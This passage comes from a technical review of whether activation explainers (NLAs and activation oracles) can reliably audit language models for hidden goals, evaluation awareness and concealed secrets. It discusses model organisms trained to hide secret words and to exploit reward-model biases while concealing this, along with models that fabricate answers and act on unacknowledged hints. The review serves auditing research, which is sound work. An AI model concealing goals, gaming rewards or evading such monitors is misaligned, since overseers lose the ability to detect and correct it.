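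They also acknowledge that Flow-NLA can still reward unsupported wording. Denamganaï's argument applies to Flow-NLA too, because if an explanation swapped "test" and "real", a reconstructor that removes noise could swap them back before using them, and the reward would stay the same.

### Training the target model to be checkable

Dingeto tried to repair the NLA and failed. Rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims raised the reward, mainly because the verbalizer repackaged its sentences, but the separate audit found no improvement. Training the target model to make its activations resemble their own reconstructions erased information that probes could previously read.

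Dingeto's proposal, called RECAP, is to train the target model so that probes can read chosen content from its activations. During training, simple classifiers try to predict that content, and their errors count against the model along with its errors in predicting text:

total loss = text-prediction loss + w · classifier loss

The weight w sets how much influence the classifiers have. Because the model and its classifiers could adapt to each other during training, Dingeto measured the results only with new probes fitted afterwards.

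RECAP worked almost perfectly on the artificial stories. New probes could recover all the chosen details, new NLAs produced correct descriptions of them, and no private codes appeared. The target model's text prediction error rose by a negligible 0.001 nats.

The results were more mixed on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, where the chosen content was whether any of 64 words had appeared in the recent text. With RECAP, 44 to 46 per cent of the words the verbalizer named had appeared, compared with about 6 per cent without it. The probes did much better. With RECAP, a new probe rated a true claim by the verbalizer above a false one about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent without it. The probe also kept most of this ability when someone edited the explanation to deceive. It would therefore be sensible to let the NLA suggest claims and use the probe to check them.

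RECAP gave the probe no advantage for words outside the chosen list. Most of the gain on listed words disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers, although using them at every tenth step preserved much of it. Extending the list from 64 to 512 words made text prediction noticeably worse. Even a successful probe shows only that the activation stores some information, not that the model uses it.

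The main obstacle for a safety case is that developers cannot easily label whether a model intends to deceive, although they can easily label which words a passage contains. The same obstacle limits the training of activation oracles.

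## Is the explainer reading the activation or guessing from the text?

Even a true explanation may contain only what an auditor could have learned from the transcript. The NLA mentioned a rabbit before Claude Opus 4.6 had written the second line of its couplet, but most people who read "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" could guess that a rabbit was coming. The NLA could guess this too, because an explainer is a capable language model and usually starts as a copy of the target. Steering the model changed the rhyme, which is better evidence of a plan.

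### How an explainer can guess correctly

Text inversion happens when an explainer recovers the words near an activation and answers from those words, as any reader of the transcript could. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) gives the example of a model that has just written about modular arithmetic. If an oracle answers that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, it may have detected uncertainty in the activation, or only the topic. Oracles are trained extensively to recover nearby text, since about 600,000 of their million or so training examples ask for the words before or after an activation. NLA explanations are under 500 tokens, too short to reproduce a long document, but a paraphrase of the last few sentences is enough to answer many questions.

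An explainer can also supply facts from its own training. For example, if the activation indicates only that a text is about Tiananmen Square, the explainer can still suggest that a Chinese model might be withholding something. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) lists such prior knowledge as one possible source of plausible details that the activation does not support.

The wording of a question may reveal the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLA verbalizers on questions and answers to turn them into oracles, and found that simple rewordings of the questions shifted scores by about ten percentage points in either direction. One pair was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question supplies a motive, so the oracle only has to answer yes. The researchers used a single narrow set of training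 questions, which probably made the problem worse. Even so, ten points is large compared with the three points their Opus 4.6 NLA gained on a classification test, from 83 to 86 per cent, over all of its reward-based training.

### Privileged information

Auditors normally have the transcript, so they need to know what an explainer adds to it. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) call information privileged if someone can obtain it by inspecting a model's internal states but not from the outside, for example by prompting. They tested Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), the trained question-answering method that activation oracles developed from, and Patchscopes, an older method that needs no training.

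In a standard benchmark for these methods, the target model reads a prompt about a subject such as the United States, and the explainer must use the activations to name a related fact, such as the country's currency. Li and colleagues added a baseline that gave the same language model the prompt and the question as plain text, with no activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the baseline both answered 64 per cent of the questions correctly. On Ministral 8B, LIT scored 61 per cent and the baseline 68. Patchscopes did much worse than the baseline on both models.

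They also tested whether text inversion could account for the scores. A separate model learned to reconstruct the prompt from the target's activations, and an ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from this imperfect reconstruction. This method again averaged about 64 per cent across the six subject areas. A good score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that LIT does more than text inversion, although the result does not prove that LIT works that way.

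In a harder test, Li and colleagues trained target models on fictional biographies, then asked LIT for details such as a person's country. When the details fitted what the person's name suggested, LIT got the country right 72 per cent of the time. When they shuffled the details among the people, accuracy fell to 3 per cent, and with wholly invented names and details it was zero. Given activations from the model trained on shuffled biographies, the explainers' answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones, so the explainers were reporting what the name suggested instead of what the target had learned.

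The opposite mistake also occurred. When the explainer had learned the invented biographies and the target had not, LIT still named the "correct" favourite food 45 per cent of the time. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, because the list of possible foods was short. But an auditor who relied on such an explainer would credit the target with knowledge that only the explainer had.

These experiments used small models and early methods, and a score of zero might mean that the facts were not in the activations. Later results are more favourable. Karvonen and colleagues found that activation oracles can recover biographical facts and harmful tendencies that a model acquired in fine-tuning and that do not appear in the input text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing NLA verbalizers to 12 models trained to hint at a secret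 word without saying it. The explanations named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions. The verbalizers could not have copied the word from the text, but they might have guessed it from the hints, so this result also needs a comparison with a model that reads only the hints.

### Tests of released activation oracles

Jakkli and colleagues tried the publicly released oracles for Qwen3, a family of open language models, on tasks closer to safety work. Some of these tasks made text inversion useless. In one, the target model worked on a problem that either included all the necessary information or left some out. For example, a complete version gave the length and width of a swimming pool, and an incomplete one gave only its area. The researchers then had the target process the same neutral words in both cases, such as "That means we only need to", so that the activations came from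 different model states but identical text.

The oracle reported missing information for 57 per cent of these snippets when something was missing and for 59 per cent when nothing was. It gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 pairs and never identified what was missing. In another test, it had to read the answer to an arithmetic problem just before the target wrote it. It kept giving the same few numbers, even for 1 + 1.

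The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. It gave a correct and specific reason at 230 of 2,300 such points. About 100 remained after the researchers removed the cases an ordinary model could solve from the preceding text. They then edited the earlier reasoning in 15 cases to give the model a different reason to stop, while keeping the words at the point of measurement the same. The oracle updated its answer correctly in eight of the 15, each time repeating a keyword from just before that point.

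In a test on politically sensitive topics, about which Qwen3 often gives false or evasive answers, the oracle detected censorship in five of nine trials with activations and seven of nine without them. It could do this from general knowledge because it started as a copy of Qwen3 and so already contained the suppressed facts. Its training had apparently made it more likely to mention them.

However, the oracle can detect some things that the text does not reveal, at least when researchers have added an artificial signal. When they shifted the target's activations very slightly towards the concept of a pirate, its text still looked normal to another language model, but the oracle mentioned "the mysteries of the sea". Jakkli and colleagues suspect that model organisms carry a similarly broad signal, which would make them easier to read than a model whose fault arose by accident.

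### What better training repaired

*Building Better Activation Oracles* describes an attempt to fix these faults. The researchers blamed much of the trouble on training questions whose answers were obvious from nearby text or missing from the activations. Questions of the second kind reward guessing. To write new questions, a language model split a passage of the target's reasoning in two and asked about the second part. The answer had to be hard to infer from the text of the first part but plausibly present in that part's activations. The researchers also trained on text that the target itself had written, supplied activations from five layers instead of one, and doubled the strength of the injected activations.

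Together, these changes raised the average score on the researchers' own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where chance is 0. A score for avoiding false statements rose from 69 to 85 per cent. The new oracle also did substantially better on a version of the test with identical words and different contexts, which is the most direct sign that it relied more on the activations.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* also disputes an earlier finding by Jakkli and colleagues that the oracle could barely recognise sycophancy, where the target changes its answer to please the user. It reports that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On one sycophancy task, the original oracle was right only half the time, but it gave "Yes" more probability when sycophancy was present. It scored 0.83 on a measure of how often it ranked a sycophantic case above an honest one, where guessing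 would score 0.5. Jakkli and colleagues had also used a ranking measure and got only 0.55 to 0.60, so the tendency to answer "No" may not explain the whole difference.

The new oracle still hallucinates frequently, and the researchers concede that in many settings an auditor could learn the same thing by reading the target's written reasoning. They also once trained a version of the oracle that received the full text instead of activations. It performed about as well, although they consider this result too uncertain to be strong evidence. A copy of the target that reads the same text computes the same activations, so it could also find hidden information. Even if the result were certain, it would show only that auditors who had the transcript and a copy of the target would gain nothing from using the oracle as a monitor, not that the oracle was guessing.

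### The dead salmon and the null test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotional scenes. That analysis tested many spots without correcting for their number. If researchers test 1,000 spots and accept a 5 per cent risk of a false positive at each, about 50 will pass by chance.

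The salmon was a null test, in which researchers run their whole method on something that cannot contain what they are looking for. For a neural network, the equivalent is a copy with the same architecture but random weights, which has learned nothing. In one such test, researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an early language model. The probes did much better than chance at every layer. But the researchers also trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and the probes on the real model did not do significantly better at any layer. Much of the information was already in the input words and survived the random layers.

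To summarise a null test, researchers count how many of B random copies score at least as high as the real model:

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

A small p means that chance and the input words are unlikely to explain the result. With 20 randomised copies of the model, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. Sound findings can pass this test. For example, probes that predict the locations of named places did significantly better on the final layers of a trained model than on randomised versions, although the input words alone accounted for much of the score.

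### Five controls for a validation study

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of Jakkli and colleagues' work, calls for two standard checks: tasks on which text inversion cannot help, and a run without activations. A study meant to support a safety case needs more checks than these, because each one catches a different error.

| Control | Error it catches |
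|---|---|
| Give a language model the transcript and the question, but no activations | Crediting the explainer with information that was available from the text |
| Give the explainer activations from a different transcript | Counting answers that come from general knowledge or from the question |
| Repeat the study on a target model with random weights | Mistaking information in the input words for something the target learned |
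| Ask neutral questions, in several wordings | Counting answers that the question suggested |
| Include cases in which the true answer is "no" | Rewarding an explainer that says "yes" too readily |

Researchers can make any of these tests too easy to pass. A weak model makes the transcript baseline too easy to beat, so the baseline model should be at least as capable as the explainer. The comparison should also be fair to the explainer, which may fail to beat the baseline if it receives too few activations. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 at explaining changes of course when it received one activation, and 2.10 when it received 50. Only the second score beat the text baseline.

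Shuffled activations are a better control than random numbers because they are real activations with the wrong content. In *Exploring generalization in NLAs*, an NLA beat a random baseline at all 28 layers of a model but did not beat a shuffled baseline at three of them. For a safety case, the shuffled activations should come from similar transcripts. If auditors swap activations between a blackmail test and a recipe, even an explainer that recognises only the topic will appear to extract detailed information from the activations.

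Randomising the target is harder for explainers than for probes. An explainer trained on the real model would probably produce nonsense from a random one because the activations would be unfamiliar, and that would prove little. The BERT researchers trained new probes for every random copy. Doing the same for an NLA would take a lot of compute. The reward-based training for one 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 processors, so 20 copies would take a month. For hidden traits, an alternative that needs less compute is to run the explainer on a model organism from before the trait was added. If the explainer reports the trait there too, its report about the altered model is weak evidence.

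The order of the options can also make a question less neutral. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether the model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then reversed the two options and averaged the results, in case the oracle favoured whichever came last. It is just as important to include cases where the correct answer is "no". If the swimming-pool study had included only incomplete problems, the oracle's 57 per cent would have looked like a modest success, but the oracle reported missing information about as often on the complete problems.

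### Subtracting the baseline

Suppose that researchers test an oracle on 100 transcripts from model organisms, half of which have a hidden goal, and that it gives the right answer for 80. With shuffled activations it gets 55 right, so it clearly uses the activations. But a language model that reads only the transcripts gets 74 right. The gain over reading the text is

80 − 74 = 6 percentage points

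Even this six-point difference could be due to chance. Suppose that only the oracle was right in 12 cases, only the transcript reader was right in 6, both were right in 68, and both were wrong in 14. Only the 18 cases where they differed help show which is better. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would still occur about 24 per cent of the time. The researchers would need a larger study, in which a split of 120 to 60 would be convincing.

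Reviewers who have already weighed the transcripts should therefore not treat the oracle's 80 per cent as independent evidence, because they would be counting most of it twice. The average gain of six points would understate the oracle's usefulness if most of the 12 extra successes came from transcripts that contained no sign of the hidden goal, so a study should report those cases separately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably score highly on all their quantitative tests of NLAs. They use those tests to compare one NLA with another, which is reasonable, but the scores do not measure privileged information.

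### Do unprompted descriptions deserve more weight?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a statement from an NLA is stronger evidence than the same statement from an oracle, because nobody suggested it to the NLA. The case of the Russian reply supports this argument. They examined five conversations in which Claude Opus 4.6 switched to a foreign language, a different one each time. The explanations mentioned the right language well before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. An NLA that simply tended to mention languages would not have produced this pattern. They also suggest that a verbalizer can infer less on its own than a model that reads the whole conversation, because it receives only a single activation.

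But some cues remain even without a question. The first-stage summaries are written under an instruction to guess at a model's thoughts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that this instruction "deliberately leads the witness". Zhang and Turner found, using false summaries, that the effects of such a first stage can last.

Unprompted text also recreates the salmon's problem, because the more explanations auditors read, the likelier they are to find a striking phrase by chance. In their tests for evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged a transcript if any of 50 explanations mentioned it, a rule they call arbitrary. If each explanation had a 1 per cent chance of a spurious mention, and these chances were independent, the rule would falsely flag

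1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 per cent

of transcripts. An oracle that answers one neutral question with a measured false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would then be much stronger evidence, even though someone prompted it.

An unprompted statement deserves extra weight when it is specific, rare in explanations of comparable transcripts and hard to guess from the text, and when the auditors decided beforehand what would count. The mentions of Russian meet the first two conditions fairly well. "This feels like a constructed scenario" is much easier to guess from the text. When an explainer reports no problem, an oracle provides better evidence, because its "no" at least answers the question and researchers can measure how often that answer is wrong.

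## How accurate are explainers when the right answer is known?

Researchers have tested explainers against known answers about traits planted in a model, the text the model read, and the causes of its behaviour. Explainers have done best on planted traits and are much less reliable about the details of a text. So far, they have added almost nothing to what a reader can predict about causes from the transcript alone.

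### Secret words and bad advice

Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on three sets of models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In the secret-word set, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B each hinted at a different word. In another, the models had learned to assume that the user was a man, or a woman, and to deny knowing which. The third was a version of Llama-3.3-70B that followed encoded instructions in its prompt and never revealed them. The researchers ran each model on prompts that tried to extract the secret, gave the oracle the activations and asked it a single question. (They had written two wordings of each question and kept the one that worked better on separate prompts.)

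The oracle named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading activations. For the encoded instructions, the scores were 59 and 52 per cent. Methods that only converse with the model were still better on one of the three sets. In the best of these, the researchers started a sentence such as "The secret is" and let the model finish it.

A score of 21 per cent means that an auditor who accepted the word the oracle suggested would be wrong about four times in five. The suggestions may still be useful as leads, since auditors can test them by talking to the model.

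The same researchers trained six models to give bad medical advice, give risky financial advice or encourage risk-taking in extreme sports. Half of the training data was ordinary chat. The oracle received the difference between the altered model's activations and the original's on a harmless prompt. An auditing agent (an AI system that conducts investigations) then used the oracle's answer to guess what the training had changed. The guesses scored an average of 2 out of 5. A score of 2 meant that the agent had identified the subject, such as risky finance, and a higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model. Only one of the six models misbehaved outside its own subject, so higher scores may not have been possible for the others. A safety case would still have to distinguish the finding that a model has learned about risky investments from the finding that it is misaligned.

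Oracles did worse on facts. The researchers trained models on the tastes and nationalities of 100 invented people, then ran them on only "My name is" and a person's name. Oracles for three open models answered about 14 per cent of questions about these people correctly, compared with 5 per cent for untrained copies, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. The low scores may be partly due to the target models, which answered over 80 per cent of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes/no versions. Their activations may therefore not have encoded the facts robustly.

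### An audit without the training data

In an auditing game, investigators receive a model with a planted fault and try to find the fault. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models, which score answers during training. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 supposed reward-model biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover the root cause, which was that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented biases.

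Agents that could only talk to the model and run an NLA could find the root cause, which earlier tools had not reliably revealed without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, applied the NLA to the response and found explanations that described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same generic text did not help. The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data. It made no difference when the search covered only the early training documents, because the agents quickly found the invented study there. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual biases the agents identified.

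This audit was easier than a real one because earlier research had located a layer that represented reward-model bias, and the researchers trained the NLA on that layer. An NLA trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown fault would not know which layer to read.

The verbalizer also began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some information about the invented study. Its mention of the study may have come from those weights instead of the activation. Either source would help an auditor find the fault, but this uncertainty makes the result weaker evidence that the NLA reads activations accurately. An NLA built from a clean model might have missed the fault.

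A larger set of auditing games gave a less favourable result. According to Denamganaï's summary, AuditBench contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Agents did better with tools that only question the model than with tools that read its internals, including activation oracles. Some tools that worked well on their own failed when an agent had to decide how to use them.

### Themes, details and confabulation

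To study confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then extracted the checkable claims from each explanation and judged whether the text supported them. Claims about a passage's theme (for example, that it concerned the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty) were right more often than claims that named a person or quoted a phrase.

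The researchers also compared the explanation of each text's last token with those of the tokens just before it, and found that claims that recurred were more likely to be true. They therefore trust themes over details and repeated claims over isolated ones. These rules are sensible for choosing what to investigate, but neighbouring activations encode much of the same text, so explanations that agree are not independent confirmations. The researchers tested the rules only on claims about the text.

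Denamganaï describes WorkspaceBench, a benchmark by Blank and colleagues that tests whether explainers can report the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. For example, a model asked for the chemical symbol of the element with atomic number 26 has to identify iron before it can answer "Fe", so the explainer should mention iron. NLAs for Qwen3.6-27B reported much of what the researchers were looking for, but nearly every explanation also contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted. Blank and colleagues concluded that claims that can't be checked deserve little confidence if the checkable ones are largely false.

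Their measure counts an explanation as faulty if it contains even one wrong claim, so it is much harsher than a rate per claim. If an explanation makes ten independent claims and each is 80 per cent likely to be true, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 per cent

An explainer that is right four times out of five would therefore score almost as badly on this measure as one that is nearly always wrong. A safety case would need the explainer's accuracy on the kind of claim the case relies on.

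NLAs can be informative about broad properties that a text never states. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether Qwen3-8B could identify the age of bloggers from their posts, the period of old books, and the native language of English learners from their essays, after removing documents that gave away the answer. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the documents. The explanations evidently contained information that the model represented but could not readily report. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so a strong reader would have less to gain from the explanations.

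Bazzani and Mossing's brief factuality training made the NLA's claims about text more accurate, but it also made the NLA less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. Its vagueness, as rated by another model, rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

One example shows how much detail was lost when the factuality reward applied throughout training. The source text advertised a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the reward described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting", which is true but too vague to be of much use. An accuracy figure therefore means little without a measure of how specific the claims are.

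The instructions for the model that judged the explanations also stated that claims about the target's inner state "earn nothing and cost nothing". The training therefore gave the NLA no direct incentive to be accurate about what the target believes or intends. This could mislead auditors, who might find the checkable claims reliable and then trust the claims about inner state just as much.

### Choosing between similar accounts

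An explanation with some false details may still help a reader decide which of two accounts is true. Denamganaï tested this with real chatbot conversations, 96 for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of the topic, the type of conversation, and what the user and the assistant did. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims. For example, if the true account described a story about shifting between realities, a false version might describe one about time travel.

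Readers then ranked the accounts using the transcript, the activation or the NLA's explanation. Their score was the share of rivals that they ranked below the true account, so guessing would give 0.5. Because some rivals may look odd even to a reader with no evidence, Denamganaï also ran each test with evidence from a different conversation and called the result the floor. The gain is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right evidence covers:

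gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

A language model that read the explanations for Qwen scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, a gain of about 12 per cent. The table gives the gains for Qwen, first with the true account in its original wording and then with a paraphrase.

| Evidence and reader | Original wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, read by a language model | 99.7% | 91.8% |
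| Explanation, read by a language model | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Explanation, compared through the NLA's reconstructor | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Activation, compared through the NLA's reconstructor | 17.7% | 2.4% |
| Activation, read by a linear probe | 17.3% | 4.9% |

In the last three rows, the gains on paraphrases are statistically indistinguishable from zero, so these readers had mostly responded to wording. A language model gained about 25 per cent from Gemma's explanations and 19 per cent from an activation oracle's answers. (The oracle received only the request "Describe this text", and at a layer on which it had not trained, so it might do better with specific questions.)

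The explanations were much more useful when the alternatives came from other conversations. In that case, a language model or the reconstructor could usually pick out the right account for Qwen, with gains of 58 to 74 per cent for readers of the explanation or the activation. NLAs thus convey what a conversation is about, but not enough detail to tell a true account of it from a similar false one.

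The transcript's result was near-perfect partly because Denamganaï kept only rivals that a model with the transcript had already rejected. The explanations also came from a single token near the end of each conversation, and the weak results from probes suggest that the activation may not have held every detail in an accessible form. Still, many audit questions require this kind of choice. For example, an explanation that conveys only the theme of a conversation would fit both "the model refused to blackmail Kyle because it thought blackmail was wrong" and "the model refused because it suspected a test."

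### Predicting what would change a model's behaviour

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test on causes. Its automated procedure, CHIVE, looks for surprising behaviour in a model's responses to mostly real user prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min), and it misstated the range of numbers the function could return in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names had evidently misled the model, because the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b".

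Each such experiment yields a claim, with a known answer, that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers kept claims as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if it had changed the rate by at most 15. Another model then saw the transcript and the claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, the model could also consult an explainer or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

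None of the tools helped the predicting model tell true claims about Gemma from false ones. The scores below cover 1,294 claims and measure how often the predicting model rated a true claim above a false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Predicting model | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
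| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and when the predicting model could consult the tools more often or read more tokens. The researchers also had another model try overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

To find out why, they examined the NLA's explanations for 479 edits that did change the behaviour. The explanations usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but only 3 stated that one caused the other. Weaker hints were common, but they mostly repeated what the transcript already showed. Adding them to the transcript-based prediction improved the score by 0.001.

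The NLA changed Claude Opus 4.8's answers, usually towards "this edit would make no difference". Opus's accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent for edits that had no effect and fell from 73 to 63 per cent for edits that did. This bias would be dangerous in a safety case. An auditor asking whether a model's suspicion that it was being tested had influenced its behaviour could lean towards "no" just because the explanations did not mention a connection.

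One error also shows that a theme repeated across explanations can mislead. A user asked Gemma what goals streamers set on the video platform Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. But xqc is a famous streamer, and famous streamers kept coming up in the NLA's explanations. With those explanations, the predicting model concluded that the default setting was irrelevant. Without them, it had noticed where the name came from and answered correctly.

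In other cases the NLA was helpful. Gemma wrote that an odd expression in some decompiled code (code reconstructed from a finished program) was there to prevent compiler optimisation. The NLA's explanations kept repeating the phrase about compiler optimisation and never mentioned decompiling. This correctly suggested that Gemma had memorised the association and would write the same thing if shown the expression alone.

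### What the CHIVE result leaves open

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues point out that answering their test questions does not require an explainer, because anyone with access to the model can edit the prompt and run it again. The test is a proxy for questions that cannot be checked this way, such as whether unspoken suspicion drove a model's behaviour. It is a good proxy only to the extent that the causes people can test by editing prompts resemble the causes they want explainers to find. The researchers also selected behaviours that were fairly frequent and had clear causes.

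The researchers did not let the predicting model intervene on the target's activations, because that would have been close to running the experiment. The test therefore doesn't cover uses of explainers that involve steering, such as changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in an NLA's explanation. The highest achievable score is also unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit. The activations may lack the causal information, current explainers may fail to extract it, or the predicting model may make poor use of the explainers' output. The researchers treat the result as negative evidence about the harder cases, but not as proof that explainers will fail there.

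A common reply is that explainers are meant to suggest hypotheses, not to choose between them. The CHIVE paper tested this on four published cases in which an NLA had helped to find the cause of a behaviour, including the Russian reply. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were given a description of each behaviour without its cause and asked for five guesses. The correct cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts for each case and model. For the language switching, Opus 4.1 guessed faulty training data first in nine of ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in three of ten.

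This weakens the claim that auditors needed the NLA to think of these explanations. However, the researchers already knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which could have influenced what they included. A list of guesses also doesn't show which one to investigate, and in the Russian case the NLA's early references to the language did suggest where to look. CHIVE accepts that explainers can still be useful for scanning many transcripts for anything unusual.

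### Hints that the explanations left out

Denamganaï looked in more detail at a single kind of cause, a hint in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions with one letter and no written reasoning. Some prompts included a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. If the model chose D with the hint but not without it, the hint had caused the answer. In matching control prompts, the hint pointed to the answer the model already preferred. The two kinds of transcript look alike, so only a second run without the hint can tell them apart.

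A reader who knew the subject could partly cheat, because the hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the control hints usually pointed to the right one. Denamganaï therefore also calculated scores using only the cases with wrong hints. Either way, readers of the NLA's explanations gained at most 8 per cent over their floor. None of the 465 explanations mentioned a hint, although most of the prompts contained one.

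The activations did contain relevant information. A linear probe trained to separate the two kinds of prompt scored 0.73 on one set of questions and 0.72 on another, where guessing would give 0.5. For Gemma-3-12B, the probe scored 0.87 and 0.76, and again none of the 630 explanations mentioned a hint. Denamganaï read only one position in each prompt, just before the answer, so NLA explanations of other positions might have mentioned the hint. But the probe could separate the prompts at that same position. An auditor who concluded from the explanations that no hint was involved would have been wrong hundreds of times.

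Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a different hint. Thirty questions had a black square beside the correct option, and the last question had the square beside a wrong one. A judge read the NLA's explanation at the final square and estimated whether the square had influenced the answer. After the first 100 training steps, neither further training nor any of their improvements to the NLA changed the score much. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about how the model would have behaved without the hint. Denamganaï's probes show that activations can contain such information, at least in other models and with other hints. Training a probe on Bazzani and Mossing's cases would help settle whether the activations lacked this information or the NLA omitted it.

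Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar-looking test with the same black squares, but its only question was whether the squares marked correct answers, which is a fact about the text. A high score would not show that an NLA can tell whether the model relied on the squares.

Auditors may also run explainers on the wrong tokens. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) asked two small models to judge ethical disputes and suggested that the narrator was in the wrong. The suggestion reduced the accuracy of one model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, from 72.3 to 62.5 per cent, but the researchers found only 113 of 500 responses that acknowledged it. They traced its influence through the activations and found that a substantial part passed through the wording of the question and through line breaks and punctuation. They did not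 test an explainer, but an auditor who ran one only on the words that seemed important could easily miss this influence.

### Why planted traits are easier to find

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues think explainers do well in auditing games because a planted trait looks out of place in an explanation. If a model has a secret word, the word may appear in explanations of unrelated prompts, and an auditor can find it by looking for concepts that are not in the prompt. Natural behaviour usually has an ordinary cause within the prompt, such as the parameter names in the randomNum example. An explanation that mentions those names looks unremarkable, and the auditor still has to work out that they caused the error.

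Narrow training can also leave the kind of broad signal that Jakkli and colleagues suspected in model organisms. Karvonen and colleagues reduced this problem in their tests of activation oracles by using models trained on a large share of ordinary chat. For the secret-word and user-gender models, chat made up 90 per cent of the training data. They still describe their test models as simplified, because real training changes a model in many ways at once.

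One argument for auditing games is that some real dangers resemble planted traits. Someone could deliberately train a model to conceal an objective, and a hidden goal that developed by accident might also persist across many prompts rather than depend on the wording of one. CHIVE tests causes within a prompt, so its negative result is weaker evidence about lasting goals. Model organisms remain the most direct test available for such goals, although researchers would need to show that an accidental goal leaves as clear a trace as a planted one.

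Explainers can also detect some natural misbehaviour. Bazzani and Mossing gave an unaltered Qwen3-8B 62 clerical tasks that it could not complete because information was missing, and kept the cases in which it reliably invented an answer without admitting it. Some of the NLA's explanations of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". About 1 per cent of explanations gave a false alarm in transcripts without an invention. The detection rate varied too much between training runs to be used for comparing NLAs, and a careful reader of the transcript might have noticed the invention anyway. Detecting an invention was also easier than finding a cause, because the NLA was reading the invented passage itself.

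## How can claims about a model's hidden beliefs be tested?

Researchers usually test a claim about a model's hidden belief by changing something that should strengthen or weaken the belief and seeing whether the explainer's reports change with it. Safety cases most need claims of this kind, such as "the model does not think it is being tested", but researchers have no known answer to check them against. By contrast, they know which trait they planted in a model organism, and they can rerun a prompt to find out what caused an answer.

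If the explainer's reports change as predicted, it has passed a test it could have failed. But one change usually affects several things in a model at once, and the explainer may be responding to any of them. The test is therefore stronger the more of these alternatives it rules out.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran three tests of this type on Claude Opus 4.6 and its NLA. They compared evaluations with real use, strengthened and weakened the model's internal signal that it was being tested, and rewrote evaluation prompts to make them more realistic.

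### Evaluations and real use

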